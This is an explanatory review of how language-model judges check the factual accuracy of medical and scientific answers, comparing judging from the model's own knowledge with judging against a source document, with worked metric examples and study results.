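# Checking scientific and medical answers from language models with and without a reference

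## What it means to check an answer for factual correctness

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer more medical and scientific questions than specialists can review. Developers and researchers therefore leave much of the checking to another language model, which reads an answer and gives a verdict or a score. They call this model a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes one that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, where physicians took around ten minutes. Its scores agreed well with the physicians', with an intraclass correlation of about 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement). Genovese and colleagues also warn that a model that can produce a flawed recommendation may endorse one.

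One remedy is to give the judge a reference, which is outside material to check the answer against, such as a journal article or a specialist's answer. Judging with a reference is called reference-grounded evaluation, and judging from the judge's own knowledge alone is called reference-free evaluation. Comparing the two is difficult because "correct" can mean that a claim is true or that a particular document supports it, and a judge can be right about one and wrong about the other.

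### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest input is an instruction and a statement to check. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* gives an example that a patient could type. The prompt tells the model to act as a medical expert, presents the statement, and asks for a reason and a verdict of true, half-true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The user supplies no document, but the prompt asks for the web domains of any relevant search results.

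A judge with a source has a narrower question to answer than one without, though it has more to read. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested judges on the citations in a long report of the kind that "deep research" systems write after searching the web. In their worked example, the claim is that a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a function near a point, is a finite sum of terms, and the citation points to an online calculus textbook. The judge receives the claim and the page's text, then scores relevance and factual support. Relevance scores 1 because the page covers Taylor series, but factual support scores 0 because the page defines the series as an infinite sum. The judge also explains the mismatch in a short written rationale. It could give the same 0 using calculus learned in training, without reading the page.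 Leung and colleagues spread their benchmark over 25 topics, from sourdough baking to black holes, partly to limit the help from such knowledge.

Scores mean different things because studies use different verdict scales. In *Cited but Not Verified*, whose evaluation pipeline Leung and colleagues reused, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give a claim 1 if the page supports it and 0 if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the matter uncertain. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale. They trained a small verifier, a model that decides whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and its scores run from −2 for strong contradiction to +2 for strong agreement. To compare it with older datasets, they merge these scores into three verdicts: support, contradict and not enough information. In medicine, "not enough information" deserves to be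 a separate verdict, because a doctor has a reason to withhold a dosage that a trial contradicts, but only a reason to look further if the article doesn't address it.

### True, and supported by a source

Factuality is whether a claim is true given the best available evidence, while support is whether a particular source backs it. The two agree in the Taylor series example, because the textbook is right and the claim is wrong, but they differ in an example from the training data for Med-V1.

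Jin and colleagues had a language model read abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, and write claims that those abstracts would support. One claim was that aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplantation more effectively than epsilon-aminocaproic acid. Both drugs slow the breakdown of blood clots. A search program then found a second abstract on the same subject. A panel of language models compared the claim with this second abstract and gave the claim the worst possible score, −2.

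The second abstract is from *Aminocaproic acid (Amicar) as an alternative to aprotinin (Trasylol) in liver transplantation* (Mangus, Kinsella and colleagues, 2014), which reviewed the records of 1,170 consecutive transplants over eight years. Of the patients, 632 received aprotinin in a low or high dose, 216 received aminocaproic acid and 322 received neither. Blood loss during the operation was lowest with aminocaproic acid.

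So the same sentence is labeled "support" against the abstract it came from and "contradict" against another. Both verdicts can be right, but neither settles whether the claim is true. Mangus and colleagues worked from records and did not assign the drugs at random. They also describe a transition from one drug to the other, so the groups may have had their operations in different years, under different surgical habits. They concluded that the switch did not lead to worse outcomes, which is milder than a reader would expect from a −2. Four years earlier, Makwana, Paranjape and Goswami (2010), in *Antifibrinolytics in liver surgery*, had found that the data and guidelines on which of these drugs to use were still insufficient. Judging factuality would require weighing all of this. A verifier compares one claim with one text, and Jin and colleagues list among the limits of their work that it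 does not directly assess study design, evidence quality or risk of bias.

A claim can also be true but lack support. When Jin and colleagues ran their verifier over clinical guidelines, they found statements that the cited article contradicted, but they stress that such statements need not be wrong in general. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) asked language models to describe places from a written brief, then scored each claim on both whether it came from the brief and whether it was correct. If the brief records 79 restaurants and the model gives a different number, the claim is a misreading. A neighbourhood name that is absent from the brief but correct for the coordinates counts as correct recall. A specific number of transit stations, which the brief does not mention, counts as hallucination, the usual term for made-up content. A judge that checked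 only for support would reject the correct name along with the invented number of stations.

In that benchmark, the brief takes precedence over outside knowledge when the two conflict. This rule works when there is one authoritative document, but not when two PubMed abstracts disagree.

### Three questions about a citation

Many answers include citations, which make them look as if someone has already checked them. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's situation and intended use of the answer.

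The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists, yet language models still cite sources that don't. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated, and that measures of citation support overestimate reliability if they assume the sources exist. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, cite an audit of nearly 2.5 million published papers that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. The audit could not distinguish careless use of AI from paper mills and deliberate misconduct.

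Cited pages fail to support the claim far more often than links fail to work. Onweller and colleagues scored the citations of 14 language models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in only 39–77% of cases. Part of that shortfall comes from a strict rule that scores anything absent or uncertain as 0. The scores also came from a language model, which the team calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. Even allowing for both, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page contains the claim.

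Automated checks address adequacy least. Jung and colleagues note that a genuine, correctly described article may concern a different population or outcome, or may justify only a weaker conclusion. Aprotinin is again an example. *Are antifibrinolytic drugs equivalent in reducing blood loss and transfusion*, a meta-analysis of trials in heart surgery, pooled six direct comparisons of aprotinin and aminocaproic acid with 399 patients. Patients on aminocaproic acid lost on average 184 ml more blood over 24 hours. An author who cites this paper for the claim about liver transplantation has a real source on the right drugs, with a result in the right direction, but for the wrong operation. Even within heart surgery, the paper would not support a claim that aprotinin reduces transfusions more than aminocaproic acid does, because the number of units of red cells that patients received did not differ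 clearly between the drugs.

Peng and Feng distinguish inadequate evidence from falsehood. A claim that fails a check because its source is missing, does not address it, or covers other patients may still be true. Jung and colleagues rate the scope for automation as high for confirming that a reference with a standard identifier exists, but low to moderate for deciding whether the reference supports the claim in context, where they want a human editor to make the final decision.

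### What the judge may be given

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) observe in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that the material a judge gets depends largely on who built the check. General-purpose judges get the user's question and the answer, sometimes with an expert answer or a list of criteria. Judges that check summaries or search-based answers usually get the underlying documents too. Each kind of material changes which question the judge can answer.

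| Material given to the judge | What the verdict can establish |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and the answer | Whether the answer fits what the judge model already knows |
| An expert answer, also called a gold answer | Whether the answer agrees with the specialist's |
| A list of criteria, also called a rubric | Whether the answer meets the listed requirements |
| The cited source | Whether that source backs the claim |
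| Retrieved sources, which a search has found | Whether anything in the search results backs or contradicts the claim |

Builders often combine these. One medical judge that Genovese and colleagues review used both an expert answer to each question and a rubric with six dimensions, including medical accuracy and completeness. Another, VeriFact, compares a written account of a hospital stay with facts retrieved from the patient's health record. It often marked sentences written by clinicians as unsupported because they included details missing from the record. Those verdicts may be right about support, but they are not evidence that the clinicians had the facts wrong.

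Papers use the term "reference-free" in different ways. In *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), a reference-free judge has no gold answer, and the analysis also excludes rubrics and outside evidence, so the judge must in effect solve the problem itself before it can grade. *SAGE* (2025) likewise classes a judge without web search as reference-free, and reserves "reference-based" for comparison with gold answers. The survey by Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, defines a reference as a text that can be taken as correct, for instance because a person wrote or validated it. It calls all other material "context", including the document behind a summary or a knowledge base behind an answer, so a method that compares a summary with the full article is reference-free. Machine translation uses the term in the same way, and *Source-Free MT Evaluation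 Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes reference-free evaluation as comparing the translation with the original text.

A "reference-free" judge that gets a good result may have had the whole article to read. For factual checking, it is more useful to reserve the term for judges given no outside material at all, because recalling a fact and finding it in a text are different tasks.

### Measuring whether a judge is right

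Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from experts. The percentage of items on which the two agree is misleading when most answers are correct. If experts find 80 of 100 answers correct and 20 wrong, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with them 80% of the time but catches none of the errors.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share of right answers that it passes. The judge that passes everything flags 0 of 20 wrong answers and passes 80 of 80 right ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the level of chance.

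Cohen's kappa instead corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes and fails items. Here the judge passes 100% and the experts 80%, so p_e = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0.

A second judge that flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and passes 65 of the 80 right ones also agrees with the experts on 80 answers.

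| Judge | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags 15 of 20 wrong, passes 65 of 80 right | 80% | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Real benchmarks have the same problem. In the data of Leung and colleagues, 79.3% of citations are relevant to their claims. The researchers report F1, a common score that combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of good items it passes. A judge that passed every citation would reach an F1 of about 0.88 for relevance, higher than six of the eight language models they tested. Its kappa would be 0, while the eight models have kappas between 0.32 and 0.64.

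Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using balanced accuracy to evaluate judges because judges mostly serve to compare models. They show that the difference a judge measures between two models' error rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by a fixed factor, equal to twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. With a balanced accuracy of 0.75, a true gap of 20 percentage points appears on average as 10. But balanced accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit a clinic where a missed dosage error does far more harm than a false alarm.

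Collot and colleagues are more critical of kappa. It can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well, and they see no point in correcting for chance when the truth is known. In medicine, the truth is often not known. The clinicians who labelled the VeriFact data agreed with one another on 88.5% of the short claims that a language model had extracted from machine-written text, but on only 66.6% of whole sentences written by people. With labels like these, a judge's score measures agreement with experts who partly disagree among themselves, so kappa is still reasonable to report alongside balanced accuracy.

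## Judging without a source, from the model's own knowledge

Without a reference, researchers ask one strong model for a verdict, count the votes of several models, or put the same question to a model many times and measure how far its answers agree. These methods take little work because nobody has to find an article or write a reference answer. However, they seldom catch errors on points that the judging model itself gets wrong.

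### A direct verdict

Asking a model directly whether a statement is true takes one prompt, and it can work well on common drug facts. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, three pharmacists and two language models checked the same 20 statements about what drugs treat, their side effects and when to avoid them. Half were true and half were false. One false statement was that sumatriptan, a migraine drug, treats dizziness and drowsiness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the pharmacists on all 20, for a balanced accuracy of 1.00. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model trained on medical text, agreed on 19, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. It wrongly rejected the claim that chlorphenamine, an antihistamine, can relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month. The sample is small, and a judge that gets 14% of such statements wrong would still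 score 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty.

The same study's headline figure, 86% agreement with the experts, is weaker evidence. It comes from a single answer that GPT-4o wrote to a woman who thinks she may be pregnant and takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The pharmacists divided the answer into 16 claims and rated 13 true, three mostly true and none false. Both models identified 13 claims and passed them all. Because the answer contained no false claims, a judge that passes every claim would have done equally well.

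The disagreements were about urgency. The pharmacists wanted the patient to stop the drug at once. The advice early in the answer was to stop after a positive test, but the advice in its conclusion was to stop immediately. GPT-4o missed this contradiction when a separate prompt asked it to look for contradictions. The fact-check took GPT-4o 42 seconds and the pharmacists an average of 18 minutes, but the study still advises against using such checks in routine care without a clinician.

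### Being able to answer and being able to grade

In *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested how much a judge without a reference depends on its own ability to answer the question. Their questions come from finance, mathematics and reasoning, not medicine.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and a reference answer for each, spending about an hour per question. One asks how a two-year telephone lease with payments totalling $21,000 affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. The correct answer is an expense of $7,875. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They corrected 15 of those 40 answers, which were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

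Six language models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three experts graded each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Removing the 14% without a clear verdict left 1,036 responses.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In single grading, a judge marked one response as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it chose between a correct response and an incorrect one. Krumdick and colleagues changed only the reference in the prompt. The table shows how well all five judges agreed with the experts on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

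| Reference given to the judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Random: the expert answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| Wrong: the expert answer, edited to contain an error | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which experts had confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| Human: the expert answer | 0.69 |

An irrelevant reference made little difference, so the gain does not come from extra text in the prompt. A wrong reference was worse than no reference because it led judges to reject correct responses, although they occasionally detected the error and disregarded the reference. GPT-4o's confirmed answers worked about as well as human-written references, with the difference within the margins of error. A reference's correctness therefore matters more than whether a person wrote it.

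The team also had each judge write its own reference, which nobody checked. They then separated the questions that the judge had answered correctly from those it had answered wrongly. These are the kappas for GPT-4o as the judge:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Pairwise, could answer | Pairwise, could not answer | Single, could answer | Single, could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
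| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Expert answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its pairwise kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. The lease example shows how a wrong reference can lower agreement. If the judge doesn't adjust for accounts that cover only nine months, its reference will be $10,500 instead of $7,875. It will then reject a correct response and pass one with the same error.

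Giving GPT-4o the expert answer restored its pairwise kappa to 0.83 on the questions it could not answer itself. This suggests that it had lacked the right answer, and that the questions were not simply harder to grade. A small model with the expert answer could even outperform a large one without it. In single grading, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with the expert answer reached 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not, compared with 0.46 and 0.16 for GPT-4o with no reference.

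These judges are two years old, but much stronger models still have the problem on questions they cannot answer from memory. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on research about perovskite solar cells, a newer type of solar cell. They used 45,441 records of experimental devices to compute the answers to 755 questions. Some questions ask for one figure from one paper, and others ask for a median or a trend across many papers. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, and 20.4% were correct.

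Claude's verdicts had a kappa of 0.98 when the prompt included the computed answer and 0.56 when it included only the question and the answer to be graded. Without the computed answer, Claude accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Kappa was at most 0.09, close to chance, on comparisons between materials and trends over the years. A judge cannot recall the median of several hundred devices if no article has stated it.

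Claude's error rates also differed across the six systems. One system ran queries on the device database, and Claude accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 6–11% for the systems that searched text. Claude therefore put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Collot and colleagues' formula, in which a judge shrinks the gap between two models by a fixed factor, works only if the judge errs equally often on both. A judge that accepts wrong answers more often from one system can widen the gap or reverse it.

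### Leniency towards wrong answers

Many judges are too lenient when they lack the right answer. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what each judge knew about a task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. In three languages, judges without the reference tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, though the average was lower. On the subset that people also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend first grading a sample with references to find out how far a judge can be trusted without them.

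In the solar cell test, the smaller judges, the open models Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, accepted 46% and 58% of all wrong answers when they didn't have the computed answers. They accepted errors most often from a system that answered only from memory, at rates of 68% and 91%. This leniency led both judges to rank that system first of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right.

Not all judges are lenient. In that test, Claude was more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Because wrong answers were far more common, the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, and Claude's estimate of overall accuracy was 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%. A developer who looked only at that estimate would think Claude was a reliable judge.

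Numerical scores can also make it hard to tell right responses from wrong ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 general prompts one at a time. The scores varied from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes the bunching to most responses looking strong in isolation. If nearly every response scores eight or nine out of ten, a small random change can reorder them, and no cut-off cleanly separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

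### Votes among several judges

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If they always err on the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

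Language models learn from overlapping text, so they often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 verdicts that one judge got wrong on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the paper's datasets, the middle verdict of the three never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. This comparison favors the single judge because the researchers identified the best one on the same items. The judges also had written criteria, so the results don't show how much their errors would overlap without any reference.

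Models that answer medical questions from memory also share errors. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked as high-risk the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm. When the researchers combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk wrong option, so no majority vote among them could have produced the right answer.

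Combining votes from several judges can still help when the judges differ enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. A mixed panel can cancel the biases of a single model, such as a tendency to rate its own text too highly, but it cannot supply a fact that all its members lack.

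Models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time on average, but they cited mostly different clinical concepts in support. One pair agreed on 94% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts. A unanimous panel may therefore give a doctor several unrelated justifications, some of which may be unsound.

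### Asking the same model again

Repeated sampling needs only one model. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Invented answers tend to vary more than learned ones. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea by comparing each sentence of an answer with several other answers to the same prompt and flagging the sentences that those answers do not support.

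Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the idea into a measure of how much the meaning of the answers varies. In their example, someone asks a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a different mutation. The method has three steps:

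1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of the probability that falls in group c. A simplified version uses the share of the answers.

If seven of ten answers are G12C and three are G12D, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or about 0.61 with natural logarithms. If all ten are the same, it is 0.

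The researchers tested semantic entropy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, including a life sciences set, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and entropy over the exact wording scored 0.69. A method based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, which is close to a direct verdict, scored 0.70.

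Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different events. Farquhar and colleagues had a model extract claims from the text, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this worked better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

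In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 1,670 questions from the British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology ten times each. The questions came from a private database, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.76. Perplexity, a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own wording, reached only 0.62.

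When specialists graded the answers to 105 of these questions, semantic entropy reached 0.97. The result from the larger set of questions is safer to rely on, because this subset is small and the grouping by meaning fully succeeded on only 30% of the questions. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), reports that when all ten answers to a question had the same meaning, specialists judged about 90% of them correct. GPT-4o was right on only about half of all the exam questions, so agreement is useful evidence that an answer is correct, though it doesn't guarantee it.

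### Errors that repeat every time

More samples would not remove that remaining tenth, because entropy depends only on how the answers divide into groups, not on which group is true. The entropy is 0 whether all ten answers are G12C or all ten are G12D. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects arbitrary errors, meaning those that change with the random choice of words, but does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous text.

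How much this matters depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models learn these misconceptions from human writing and repeat them with little variation. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all sampled answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time.

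Wind and colleagues found a similar pattern in radiology. They measured the stability of each model's answers over repeated samples, where 100% means the model always chose the same option. Without documents, stability averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk wrong ones. A hospital that used low stability as a warning sign would miss many dangerous errors or send many correct answers for review.

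*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on known medical errors. After allowing for scores on a medical exam benchmark, it found that models that applied a concept more consistently were more prone to the known errors about it. This is a correlation over 440 pairs of models and concepts, and it does not show that consistency causes the errors.

A model can also repeat the same verdict consistently and be wrong. Han and colleagues had Claude grade a sample of 300 answers a second time without the computed answers, and it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, although its kappa with the truth was only 0.56. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use whose verdicts were more than 95% repeatable but depended strongly on which of two answers came first. *No Free Labels* used the majority verdict from five runs, but GPT-4o still scored only 0.16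 in single grading on the questions it could not answer.

### Which facts suit this method

Direct verdicts, votes and repeated samples all work best on facts that many texts state in the same way. Every drug handbook lists what sumatriptan treats, so a model's training data repeats the same statement many times and seldom contradicts it. Most of the 20 drug statements were of this kind, which helps to explain the near-perfect scores.

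A recent finding may be missing from the training data, or may appear in only a few texts while many older ones state the previous view. A judge that relies on memory may then mark a correct, up-to-date answer as wrong. When a question is disputed, a one-word verdict doesn't show that the training texts conflict. For example, one abstract supported the claim about aprotinin in liver transplantation and another contradicted it. A judge without a source could return either verdict without telling the reader which study supports it.

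*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* cites a test of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on questions about Japanese guidelines for high blood pressure. The model was right 80% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time where the evidence behind the recommendation was weaker. Newer models would probably do better on both, but knowing more would not settle questions on which specialists have only weak evidence.

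Many texts can agree on a false claim, as common misconceptions show. A user who relies on a judge model's own knowledge therefore needs some reason to think that the most frequent statement on the subject is also true.

### Checking against a medical knowledge graph

Checking relies less on a model's memory if the facts are in a database that specialists maintain. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called FAITH. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a link that marks a cough as a symptom of a lung disease. FAITH uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies into 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million links. Zhou and colleagues call FAITH reference-free because it needs no expert answer, but it does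 use outside material, so it falls between judging from memory and judging against a source.

A language model first breaks the answer into claims with three parts, such as "dry cough – symptom of – bronchiectasis". FAITH matches both entities to concepts in the graph, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" count as the same thing, and finds the shortest path between them. It then scores the claim:

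W = S / (Σ e^(α·PR_i)/u_i + 1/u_last)

S measures how similar in meaning the links on the path are to the relation in the claim. In FAITH, it is meant to distinguish "indication" from "contraindication", which can both link a drug directly to a disease. The sum runs over the entities between the two ends of the path. PR_i is the PageRank of entity i, which measures how central it is in the graph, and α is a constant set at 100. A path through a very general concept such as "disease" therefore counts for less than one through a specific concept. The u terms measure how often each link on the path occurs together with the relation in the claim.

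When two entities are directly linked, the sum is empty and the score is S × u_last. Scores range from −1, when a claim contradicts established knowledge, to 1, when it strongly agrees. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

Twenty British clinicians graded answers to 16 medical exam questions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their grades, the highest of any automatic method tested. BLEU, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.08. Rewording an answer barely changed its FAITH score.

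FAITH was less precise at locating errors. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified it with an F1 of 0.62. In 84% of cases the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones, so FAITH can narrow a reviewer's search but not replace it. Refusing the questions with the lowest FAITH scores also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest more than refusing the questions it was least certain about.

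The main gap is the graph's coverage. If an entity has no match in the graph, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average, so an answer that recommends an invented drug could still score well if its other claims are sound. A true claim can also score badly because the graph lacks the relevant link. When Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% false links, performance fell. Errors in extracting the claims also affect the score.

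The three-part format has no obvious place for a dose, a patient group or a comparison between two drugs, so the aprotinin claim would lose most of its content before FAITH scored it. Since the graph records settled medical knowledge, a recent or disputed finding is likely to be missing from it too.

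## Showing the judge the source document

A knowledge graph covers settled facts in a fixed format. A developer can instead give the judge the document the answer is based on, such as the trial report it cites or the passages a search returned. The judge can detect some errors only this way, because the answer reads the same whether it is right or wrong.

### One answer, two sources

Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by people. Asked how much people usually pay to add a second floor to a house, a model replied that it could not tell from the passages. The annotators marked this as an error because one passage gave a range of prices per square foot. A judge given only the answer found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the answer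 and pointed to the prices.

Suppose the search had returned passages with no prices in them. The same reply would then have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply has the same input in both cases. If it flags the reply as wrong with probability q, it is right with probability q when the passages contain a price and with probability 1 − q when they do not. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5 for any q.

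Knowing how often such replies are wrong does not help the judge tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and giving every reply the more likely verdict still leaves balanced accuracy at 0.5. A more capable judge would do no better, because no amount of processing can recover a distinction that the input does not contain (the data-processing inequality in information theory).

The judge's own knowledge can fill in some of the missing information. If the judge gives the right verdict on a share k of the cases and guesses on the rest, its balanced accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, or 0.5 + k/2. This comes to 0.6 if its knowledge covers a fifth of the cases and 0.8 if it covers three fifths.

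Even a complete knowledge of medicine may not be enough for a judge to decide whether a cited source supports a claim. One abstract supported the aprotinin claim and another contradicted it, and a judge could not work out from knowledge of the drugs which abstract an answer cites. Whether the claim is true does not depend on which abstract the judge receives, so the judge could in principle assess its truth from its own knowledge. It cannot do this for facts it never learned, such as the results of a trial published after its training.

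Even without the source, a judge can spot some errors, such as an implausible number or a sentence that contradicts the one before it. The argument assumes that right and wrong answers look alike, which is not true in these cases, so only experiments can show how much the source adds.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran each judge twice on the same items, once with the source and once without it, using otherwise identical prompts. The judge without the source still received a list of the kinds of error to look for and, on some datasets, the user's question. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the main judge and repeated the most important tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the labels came from seven public datasets, so the researchers did not decide for themselves what counted as an error.

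One of these datasets, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 collections in which people decided whether a document supports a claim. The team sampled 100 claims from each. Showing the three judges the document raised their balanced accuracies from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. By the formula above, the share of cases in which they identified the right verdict without guessing rose from 13–17% to 55–59%. The document helped on all 11 collections. It reduced the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%, which implies that the share of unsupported claims the judge caught rose from about 58% to 74%.

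The task was harder on RAGTruth because the judges had to quote the faulty text. The F1 scores below measure how much their quotations overlapped with the passages people had marked as faulty, across 250 answers with errors and 50 without.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

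Opus, the most capable and by far the most expensive of the three judges, scored lower without the source than Gemini did with it. Capability mattered mostly when the judges had the source. The gap between the best and worst judge was 0.03 without it and 0.14 with it. All the scores are low, partly because the judges flagged too much text. In answers with no errors, they flagged 73–80% of the text without the source and 25–57% with it.

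This habit makes some measures of success misleading, because a judge that quotes nearly the whole answer as suspect will also quote the errors in it. On a larger sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 95% of them without the source and 92% with it when any overlapping quotation counted. When a small language model instead decided whether each of Gemini's complaints pointed at a real error, the source raised the share found from 65% to 91%. Kumar and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on the LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth results above, which do not depend on how found errors are counted.

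The source often helps because the judge wrongly flags fewer correct statements. In a test on news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769.

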